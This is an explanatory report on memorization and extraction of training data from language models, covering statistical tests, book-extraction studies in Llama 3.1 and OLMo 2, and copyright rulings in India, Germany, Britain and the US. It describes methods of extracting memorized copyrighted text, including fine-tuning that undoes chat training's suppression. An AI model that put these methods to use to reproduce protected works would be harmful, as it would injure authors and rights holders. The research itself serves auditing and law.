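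Many false alarms remained. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues revisit the study and list two kinds of text that GPT-2 found very probable without having memorized it: simple sequences, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and repeated phrases, such as "I love you" over and over. The GPT-2 researchers filtered these out by keeping only outputs whose probability was unexpectedly high compared with a second measure of predictability, from either a smaller model or zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text compresses well under zlib, so if GPT-2 gives a high probability to a text that zlib can barely compress, repetition does not explain the high probability.

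Later studies mostly prompted a model with the start of a known training passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the rest. Probabilistic extraction instead uses the probability p that the model generates the rest in one attempt. The chance of at least one copy in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, that chance is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000. More generally, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

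Researchers often count a 50-token suffix as extracted if p, the model's probability of generating it, is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the suffix's tokens must have an average probability of at least about 0.87 each (0.87⁵⁰ is roughly 0.001). Few 50-token stretches of ordinary prose are that predictable.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper and others, 2025) applied this method to 50 books and 17 models whose weights anyone can download. Some of the models had memorized entire books almost word for word. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, generated the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, as one continuous text with small deviations. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reprints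 part of this output. Cooper regards it as well established that commercial chat systems have also memorized large amounts of copyrighted text.

### Adding up the near-copies

Near-copies can add substantially to the chance of extraction, as they did for the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, but a 50-token suffix has too many variants to compute the probability of each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions differ from the original in at most two places. Estimating the combined probability of the near-copies by sampling is also slow. If that probability is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples for a single passage.

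In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper and colleagues present a way to estimate this risk with less computation. Beam search builds several continuations side by side. At each step, their program extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. At the last step, it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

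The total is a lower bound because it leaves out any near-copies that the program discarded along the way. It can't be too high, since the 800 continuations are all different and their probabilities are known exactly. The method takes roughly as much computation as drawing 20 random samples. For one *Gatsby* passage in a smaller Llama model, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of an estimate based on 10,000 samples. Twenty random samples for the same passage produced no near-copy.

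OLMo 2 32B, the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3's predecessor, could reproduce 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly with a probability of at least 0.001. Including near-copies raised that share to 2.57%, and for some passages it raised the probability from zero to more than 0.85. Under top-k sampling, an exact copy has zero probability if even one of its tokens is not among the k most probable, although the model might reproduce the rest of the passage nearly perfectly.

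### Scoring seen and unseen text alike

A looser definition of a copy also makes coincidental matches more likely, so it becomes more important to check how often a model matches text it never saw. *First Principles* starts with a deliberately silly experiment in which Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 that appeared after its training. It copied 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. Anyone who tested only the first group could have reported a very high extraction rate.

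The same mistake is possible with a serious method. *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a text as memorized if a search program can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. Testing Llama 2 13B with a slightly different rule for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. That prompt contained several of the remark's words. Finding a shorter prompt for Gretzky's line therefore can't establish that the model memorized it, though it may well have.

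The researchers' remedy is to compare candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the training data, with matched controls, which are passages known not to be. They select both groups in the same way so that the passages match in source, format and length. Before looking at any scores, they fix the model, the rule for choosing prompts, the decoding method and the scoring method. They then score both groups in the same way, use the control scores to set a threshold, and count a candidate as memorized only if it scores above that threshold.

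Anything that makes a text easier to produce, whether or not the model was trained on it, also raises the controls' scores and therefore the threshold. In the repetition experiment, for instance, the controls score as high as the candidates, so no candidate stands out.

### What the p-value guarantees

The population version of the method uses a conformal p-value, which is based on ranks. For a candidate and N controls:

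p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

A candidate that beats all 99 controls has a p-value of 1/100. If three of the controls do at least as well as the candidate, the p-value is 4/100.

If the model never trained on the candidate, and the candidate came from the same selection process as the 99 controls, the candidate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 1% chance of coming first and a 4% chance of coming in the top four. More generally, for any α, an unseen candidate has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. This holds however the scores are distributed, as long as the candidate and controls are exchangeable, meaning that swapping an unseen candidate with any control would not change the probabilities. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make the test stricter.

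With N = 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate α of 0.1%, α(N + 1) is 5.001, which rounds down to 5. A candidate must therefore score above the threshold set by the fifth-highest control score. The smallest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls can support is 1 in 5,001, so a stricter claim needs more controls.

The p-value is the chance that an unseen passage would rank this high, not the chance that the model hasn't memorized the passage. The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over the sets of controls that the researchers might have drawn. For 95% of such sets, a nominal rate of 0.1% corresponds to a true rate between 0.03% and 0.20%.

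The limit on false positives applies to each passage separately, so false claims add up when thousands are tested. Testing 5,000 unseen passages at a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about five false claims on average. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5%, the standard correction for multiple tests would require about 100,000 controls.

### Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2

OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers can check what it contains. Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 candidates from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the 32-billion-weight model 50 tokens of each and tested it on the next 10 or 50. The first two rows of the table use greedy decoding, and the last two use generation probabilities under top-k sampling with k = 40.

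| Measure | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches among training passages | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above the threshold, less 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor in the second row comes from the p-value formula, so it includes one more match than the controls produced. For 10-token suffixes, the floor accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extractions, though the comparison can't show which ones. For 50-token suffixes, the whole floor comes from a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from before the cut-off.

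The 50-token test finds more than twice as much memorization as the 10-token test at the same false-positive rate, even though it produces a tenth as many exact matches. The model must assign a 10-token suffix a probability close to 1 before the suffix counts as evidence, because it predicts many unseen suffixes of that length very well. A 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about 1 in 110,000. The usual cut-off of 0.001 would be far too low for 10 tokens and stricter than necessary for 50.

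The comparison also separates memorization from the general skill of larger models, because better predictors score higher on the controls too. With unrestricted sampling and the same target of 0.1%, the corrected rate for 50-token suffixes was 2.74% for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, 3.68% for the 13-billion version and 3.70% for the 32-billion version. At looser settings, the largest model's rate was clearly higher than the middle one's.

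### Four books in Llama 3.1

There is no population to sample from when measuring how much of a single book a model has memorized, so Cooper and colleagues tested every part of four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books in Llama 3.1's training data. They slid a 100-token window along each book, using the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix, so that many overlapping windows covered each sentence. The control was a book by the same author published after the training data ended. The threshold was the highest score of any window in the control, rounded up to the next power of ten.

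The table shows the results for the 70-billion-weight model.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share of the book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

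The thresholds are stricter than they look. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens means an average of about 0.38 per token, and no 50-token stretch of the author's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* was more predictable than that. Most of the memorized text also has a probability far above the thresholds. Raising the thresholds 100,000-fold lowers the first three shares only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

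The books differ greatly, and four titles are too few to explain why, but they do show that a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it the model retained. *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, had only one window above its threshold, and its other scores resembled those of Finder's later novel, which was not in the training data.

Thresholds do not carry over between models either. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the threshold was 10⁻²⁴ in the 70-billion-weight model and 10⁻³⁶ in the 8-billion-weight version, presumably because the smaller model predicts unseen prose less well. A score that is unremarkable in the larger model could therefore be strong evidence of memorization in the smaller one.

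These results have no guaranteed false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they are not separate draws from a pool, and the ranking argument does not apply. The threshold is the unseen book's best score.

### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores above the threshold set by the controls and that someone could generate within a realistic number of attempts.

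Extracting text within 100,000 attempts, for example, requires a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7% with up to five edits per suffix. The remaining memorized text, more than half of the book, is in the weights but would almost never appear in the output. This distinction may matter in law, since *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that courts will find a copy inside a model only where the work is straightforward to extract.

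Across 800 outputs per prompt, beam search reproduced 10.4% of the novel exactly, including 1.8% that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. Someone without the book would have to guess which of the 800 outputs was right, however, and the most probable output for each prompt gave 6.1%. All these figures also assume that the user already has the book and can supply 50 tokens of it at a time.

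### Flawed controls

A text published after the training cut-off can still contain passages from the training data, because new Wikipedia entries reuse old sentences and new novels quote old poems. If such a passage is used as a control and scores high, it raises the threshold and hides memorization of other passages. Cooper and colleagues found 12 contaminated passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. At the strictest setting, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, removing those 12 raised the corrected memorization rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

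For whole books, the highest score in the control books sets the threshold, so one famous quotation could raise it enough to ruin the comparison. The researchers traced the high-scoring passages in each control book using Claude and web searches, and a person checked each one before removing it. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, quotes both *The Hunger Games* and "The Raven". This step needs care because removing a passage that is really new would lower the threshold and make false claims of memorization more likely.

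Poor matching is the more dangerous flaw because it can push the true false-positive rate above the stated one. This happens when the controls are harder to predict than the candidates would be without training, which makes the threshold too low. Sometimes no good match exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a test of the old ones has to use other unseen mysteries or general English prose, and the researchers have to disclose that.

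Even a control book by the same author may be an imperfect match. Web pages have discussed *The Da Vinci Code* for years, as they have the first Harry Potter book, but the model could not have trained on pages about the control. This difference could explain some passages that score just above the threshold, but it probably doesn't explain long passages that score many orders of magnitude higher.

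### When extraction fails

The matched comparison limits false claims of memorization but not missed cases. All 5,000 candidates in the Wikipedia test were in OLMo 2's training data, yet more than 97% of the 50-token suffixes fell below the threshold. Failure to extract a passage therefore does not show that a model was not trained on it.

A model with a low score may still have memorized the passage. A longer prefix might have led the model to reproduce it, or a score that allows small changes might have detected it. Further training can also change what a model will reproduce, and this effect is the subject of a dispute about books in commercial models.

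### Does fine-tuning uncover memorized books?

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, argue that commercial models contain far more of the books they trained on than their normal output suggests. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, which newer models have since replaced. They fine-tuned each model on one author's works to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave it summaries of excerpts from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The 81 test books came from 47 authors.

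GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, but afterwards the longest unbroken copy from any of the models exceeded 460 words. The choice of author for fine-tuning hardly mattered. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated writers, and in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on artificial stories led to much less copying. Liu and colleagues conclude that the books were already in the weights and that fine-tuning on real literature restores access to them.

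Their best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, comes from a measure they call book memorization coverage. They generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and compared every output with the entire book. A word in the book counts as covered if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also occurs in some output. They excluded five-word runs that appear in the prompt, to allow for summaries that quote the book.

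Cooper, whose own studies use a competing measure, accepts the long copies as genuine but calls the coverage figure invalid. Its five-word minimum is far below the usual 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and a capable model will write many common five-word phrases by chance. The method also generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which creates many more opportunities for chance matches. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no output contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was meant to match.

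The second objection is that the prompts may give away the answer. A summary half as long as the excerpt supplies the names, events and many of the words, in order. If it mentions that Frodo and a companion called Sam decided one night to go down to the marsh, a model could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized anything. Removing five-word runs shared with the prompt would not exclude that sentence, because the summary has the same words in a different arrangement.

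Cooper also objects that the paper does not report how long the matches are. A version of the paper does, and the breakdown supports much of the criticism. The table shows the share of covered words by the length of the longest matching run each word belongs to.

| Length of the run | Fine-tuned on the same author | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on others |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
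| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Average coverage was 35% in the first group and 49% in the second, so runs of 50 words or more make up only a few percent of a typical book. But in GPT-4o's output, such runs covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. Chance phrases and helpful summaries can't explain copying on that scale.

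Another result suggests that leaked wording is an unlikely source of the longer copies. About 40% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a part of the book that the summary didn't describe, so their wording probably didn't come from the summary.

Liu and colleagues also ran two controls to measure how much coverage arises by chance. Comparing a book directly with an unrelated one gave an average of 0.9%, while comparing it with a model's outputs for an unrelated book gave 11.1%. The second figure is well below the main results but too high to ignore. It is probably too low as a baseline, because the prompts described a different book and so could not leak the tested book's wording.

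The results with artificial stories point to the same problem. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4o's output covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, but its longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues treat this as minimal extraction. Cooper replies that 19.4% coverage cannot both be negligible in a control and mean, in the main results, that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

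The two sides agree that chat training can hide memorized text without removing it. Liu and colleagues could check this with Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released versions from before and after chat training. The earlier version reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. Chat training cut the model's coverage of the test books to 10–25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it back to 50–80%. The coverage figures have the weaknesses already described, but the models and books were the same throughout, so a change this large is hard to explain by chance phrase matches alone.

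They disagree more sharply about whether the output could replace the original books. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could. Cooper answers that a "covered" book consists of fragments scattered through other text, and that a person would need the original book to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone would have cost at least $11,500.

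Cooper asks for a matched comparison that applies the same fine-tuning, summaries and scoring to novels published after the models were trained. Without that comparison, the long copies are good evidence that the models memorized substantial parts of some books, but nobody can say how much of the 85–90% is memorization.

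## Auditing what a model was trained on

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested books they already suspected were in the training data. Authors, publishers and benchmark creators often start by asking whether the model trained on a particular item. How well they can answer that depends on whether they can examine the training data, the model's token probabilities, or only its output.

Knowing that a model was trained on an item does not settle whether its weights still contain the item or whether ordinary users will ever see it. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was trained on *Killer Instinct* but retained almost none of it, and much of what it memorized from *The Da Vinci Code* would almost never appear in its output.

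### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it directly for the item. The usual tool is a suffix array, the sorted index that deduplication software also uses. Because the index is sorted, a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion entries.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a search tool of this kind, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built for the institute's own models. The tool finds the longest stretches of an Olmo model's reply that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. This takes a few seconds.

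The tool's developers warn that a retrieved document did not necessarily cause the reply. If a model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the search may return a few travel pages containing the same sentence, but the model would have written it without them. A page that did influence the reply may have worded the fact differently, in which case the search would miss it.

Showing that a document caused an output requires retraining the model without it, as Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues did with their 400 small models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a test that needs less computation. The researchers gave a model one more training step on a document and measured how much more probable a particular fact became. The documents that stated the fact were often not the ones with the largest effect, although the two groups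 overlapped more in larger models.

If a search of the data from every stage of training, including any fine-tuning, finds nothing, the exact text was not there. But the model may still have trained on near-duplicates, which were enough for the models of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues to complete passages deleted from their training data. Few commercial developers publish their data, so most outsiders have to work from the model itself.

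### Membership inference

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. The simplest method is to compute the model's loss on the item and guess that it was included if the loss is below some threshold. This fails for predictable text, which has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

Most improved methods try to correct for how predictable a text is. Some subtract the loss of a second model trained on different data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi et al., 2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least probable tokens in a text. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, while a text from the training data should contain fewer.

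Early results overstated how well the methods worked. Shi and colleagues used Wikipedia pages about older events as members and pages about events after the models' training as non-members. A program could separate many of these pages by looking for "2023" in the text, without using the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr tried simple methods of this kind on eight published test collections and found that they outperformed the best membership tests.

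In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues instead drew members and non-members from the same sources. They applied several methods to Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, and in most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons: large models train on each item only once or a few times, and many non-members overlap heavily with members. The Hubble experiment supports the first reason, since a single copy of a book extract was barely detectable.

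The strongest methods use many models for comparison. Hayes and colleagues tested one of these, the likelihood ratio attack, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained reference models on different random samples of web text, so that each item was in some training sets and not in others. This let them estimate how the loss on item x is distributed in each case and compute:

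ratio = p(observed loss | trained with x) / p(observed loss | trained without x)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that x was in the training data. The method did better than chance on models with up to 1 billion weights, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. For many items, the result depended so much on random details of training that it was no more reliable than a coin flip. An outsider could hardly repeat this for a commercial system, because it requires similar training data and many expensive training runs.

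The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues published in 2026 also works as a membership test, and it needs only the finished model. At a threshold that would wrongly flag about 0.1% of unseen Wikipedia passages, it flagged about 2.7% of the passages in OLMo 2's training data. The test detects few of the training passages, but its positive results are much stronger evidence of membership than those of earlier methods.

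### What a positive or negative result means

Suppose a test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members. In a pool of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag 50 members and 10 non-members. A flagged item from this pool therefore has an 83% chance (50 in 60) of being a member. The test leaves 950 members and 990 non-members unflagged, so an unflagged item still has a 49% chance of being a member. The chance was 50% before the test, so a negative result is almost no evidence that an item is a non-member.

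The value of a flag also depends on how likely membership was beforehand:

| Chance of membership before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.96% |
| 10% | 36% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 83% | 49% |
| 90% | 98% | 89.6% |

Someone testing an obscure private page should therefore be much more cautious about a flag than someone testing a popular website that most crawlers visit. With the rates from the OLMo 2 comparison, a flag would raise a 50% chance to about 96%, while no flag would again leave it at 49%.

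An owner of many items can combine weak results. If a publisher tests 1,000 articles, the same test should flag about 10 if the model trained on none of them and about 50 if it trained on all of them. If the articles are independent, chance would almost never produce such a large difference.

But combining results does not correct a biased test. If this publisher's style is unusually predictable, the true false-positive rate for its articles might be 5% instead of 1%. The test would flag about 50 articles even if the model had trained on none. Testing more articles would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which develops this approach for whole collections, therefore requires comparison texts from the same source that the model could not have trained on, such as an author's unpublished drafts.

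### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Developers usually check for this by searching the data for runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. OpenAI did so before training GPT-3, but according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a bug left some overlaps in the data, and retraining the model would have been too expensive.

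Searching for shared wording also misses paraphrased test questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased test questions that matched GPT-4's scores on the originals. The usual overlap checks did not detect the paraphrases.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes how outsiders with access to token probabilities can test for a whole benchmark file at once. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that never trained on the file is no more likely to give that order the highest probability than any other. The auditor shuffles the questions, say, 99 times and compares the probabilities of all 100 orders. If the published order ranks first, the p-value is 1/100, by the same reasoning as in the matched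 comparison. The test can miss a model that trained on the questions separately or in a different order.

An auditor can also use a membership test to estimate what share of a benchmark was in the data. Suppose the 5% and 1% rates from the earlier example apply, and the test flags 15 of 500 questions, or 3%. It would be wrong to conclude that 3% of the benchmark was in the training data. The estimated share is:

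(0.03 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.5

So about half the questions were probably in the data, although the auditor cannot tell which. But with only 500 questions, chance variation in the number of flags makes any share from about 12% to 88% plausible.

Contamination may have little effect on scores, as Bordt and Pawelczyk found when they planted only a few copies of each question. To measure the effect, researchers can write new questions that are as difficult as the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for a popular mathematics test. Some models scored several points lower on the new questions, but the strongest ones scored about the same on both.

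### Memorization rates that developers publish

Some developers report how often their models complete passages from the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives rates for 50-token passages of 0.24% for the model with 8 billion weights, 0.55% for the one with 70 billion and 1.03% for the one with 405 billion. An author can't use these averages to find out whether a model memorized a particular book, because even a popular book barely affects an average over trillions of tokens. The 70-billion-weight model, for example, generated the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

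The smallest model's rate can be higher than the share of the data it could store, which is at most about 0.06% of 15 trillion tokens at 3.6 bits per weight. Meta weighted its results by how common different kinds of passages are in the data, so a frequently repeated licence counts more than a rare page, even though the model has to store it only once. Some of the completed passages were probably also easy to predict.

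The definition of a match can affect the measured memorization rate more than the choice of model does. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also uses 50-token prefixes and suffixes, but counts both exact copies and approximate ones, in which up to 10% of the tokens differ. On average, the approximate rate was about 24 times the exact rate. A reader who compares one developer's exact rate with another's approximate rate could conclude that the wrong model memorizes more.

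Rates can also be misleading outside the study they came from. In the Indian news agency ANI's suit over ChatGPT, a professor advising the court cited a finding that memorization occurred in about 0.03% of sampled images, mostly ones with more than 100 duplicates. The figure, which appears in the Delhi High Court's *DHC OpenAI v ANI Judgement* (2026), matches the 2023 search of Stable Diffusion by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues. That search tested an image model with captions that were especially likely to produce copies, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles.

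### When an auditor has only the output

People who can use only the finished product have to determine whether an answer came from the model's weights. Many chatbots search the web and add the results to the prompt before answering (retrieval-augmented generation), so they can quote an article that was never in their training data.

This problem undermined ANI's case. ANI cited nine ChatGPT answers that it said copied its work, and argued that the underlying models had memorized its articles. The articles listed in the judgment date from August and September 2024, but GPT-4's training had ended in April 2022 and GPT-4o's in April 2024. The Delhi High Court concluded that memorization could not explain the answers and that ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles from ANI's website.

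That reasoning is sound for those examples, but it doesn't show whether the models had memorized older ANI articles. The court left the general question of memorization for trial. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's analysis, adds that ANI produced no other examples of its material being used in training. ANI would have had better evidence if the models had reproduced distinctive articles from before the cut-off with web search turned off.

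One of ANI's examples was an interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra. ChatGPT first paraphrased her, so ANI asked it to try to say "exactly what she said", and part of the quotation it then gave matched ANI's article. The court described this as an adversarial prompt and held that the quotation probably belonged to Chopra's mother, not to ANI. But the interview was in Hindi and ANI had translated it into English, so the match was better evidence that the wording came from ANI than a match with an ordinary quotation would have been. The match still did not show which website the text came from, because ANI supplies news to other outlets.

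The July 2026 decision only refused a temporary injunction. The court provisionally held that storing articles during training counts as reproduction, but that Indian law permitted it in this case as fair dealing. ANI has appealed, and in September the court asked OpenAI to reply, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

### Do the weights contain copies?

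The German music rights society GEMA avoided ANI's problem when it sued OpenAI over song lyrics. As the Delhi High Court pointed out, GEMA's evidence excluded ChatGPT's online search, and the chatbot repeatedly produced the lyrics from ordinary prompts. So the lyrics must have come from the model's weights.

In its November 2025 judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, the Munich Regional Court accepted a comparison between the original lyrics and the output from simple prompts as proof of memorization. It held that the memorized lyrics were reproductions under German law because they were physically fixed in the model and people could perceive them indirectly. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court found separate reproductions in the model and in its output. The German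 exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data, but not training the model.

The court's method is convincing for a long, distinctive text. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a whole song's lyrics by chance, so a comparison with lyrics outside its training data would add little. For a short chorus or a common phrase, a court using the same method could mistake prediction for memorization. The output also could not show which of many lyrics websites OpenAI had copied. The case is now before Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

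In July 2026 GEMA won a second case, against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. Munich Regional Court I prohibited, among other acts, reproducing altered versions of GEMA's songs as well as the originals. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report in the union newsletter The Freelance, says that the court again found memorized works in the model and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which store pictures and music imperfectly. The comparison supports the point that a copy need not be exact. But a JPEG always decodes to the same picture, whereas a generative model may produce a memorized work in most attempts or in one out of billions.

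Britain's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion a week before the first Munich ruling. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge wrote that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one. However, the parties had not contested this point, and the court noted that Getty did not claim that the model was a copy of its photographs or contained any. Getty had also dropped its claims about training because there was no evidence that it took place in Britain, and had dropped its claims about copied outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

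Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because creating its weights in Britain would have infringed copyright. The High Court of Justice rejected this argument, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports. The appeal depends largely on whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If Getty's argument succeeds, a model could be an infringing copy even if it had memorized none of Getty's photographs. The High Court's decision is therefore weak authority on whether a memorized photograph counts as a copy, and the appeal might not settle that question either.

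German legal scholars disagree about the first Munich ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds the core of its reasoning on copies in the model convincing, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. TechnoLlama's legal blog post *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* accepts that models memorize but objects to the court's use of the word "storage". On this view, the important legal question is whether the model can reproduce the work.

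These positions are closer on the facts than they seem. The weights contain no separate file for a song, and each weight contributes to many different outputs, so Peukert's description is reasonable for individual weights. Yet the weights as a whole can contain enough information to produce one song word for word, as ordinary prompts in the GEMA case showed. The disagreement is about whether the law should call that information a copy.

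### Lemley and Cooper's test

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper consider when a model contains a copy of a work. A model stores statistical relationships, which for some works are strong enough to generate the text. Because generation usually involves chance, the law has to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is itself a copy. Lemley and Cooper find little help in the American statute or in earlier cases. They predict that courts will look at what the model can do, and will find that it contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in its output.

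This is Lemley and Cooper's prediction about current American law. They call the result unsatisfying and suggest changing the law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, including one against Meta, but had no clients as of July 2026.

The test is clear at the extremes. Song lyrics that appear after a simple request are straightforward to extract, while a passage from a novel with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is not. Many cases lie between these, such as *The Da Vinci Code*, parts of which Cooper and colleagues could extract only with many attempts and with prompts taken from the book. A court would have to decide how many attempts are too many, and whether someone who needs the book to write the prompts has extracted it from the model.

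Peukert's objection to the Munich ruling also applies to this test. If parameters do not represent any particular work, they do not become a copy just because someone finds an easy prompt. Critics could also argue that the test is too narrow, because a text that is difficult to extract would still count as memorized under Cooper and Grimmelmann's earlier definition.

Another difficulty is that extraction can become easier or harder without much change in what the model has stored. An output filter can block copied text without changing the weights. In Llama 3.1 405B, chat training made text from books harder to extract, and later fine-tuning largely reversed this. Under a test based on extraction, the same book might count as a copy in the original model, not in the chat version, and again after fine-tuning.

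Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of copyright. If copyright is meant to protect authors from competing copies, a test based on access makes sense, because text that nobody can obtain does little harm. If making an unauthorized copy is wrong in itself, it should not matter how hard the copy is to read. A developer who releases the weights also gives up control over filters and fine-tuning, so a court might reasonably judge an open model by what a skilled user could extract from it.

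### What ordinary users are likely to see

American courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of all its training data. Evidence about output has mattered more, and the two sides have interpreted it very differently.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case brought by a group of authors, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama models recite the authors' books. No model produced more than 50 tokens from any book. The authors' expert obtained 50 tokens in 60% of tests from the model most prone to reciting the books, but agreed that it could not reproduce a significant percentage of them. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. The Delhi High Court later quoted these findings and described the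 amounts as insignificant.

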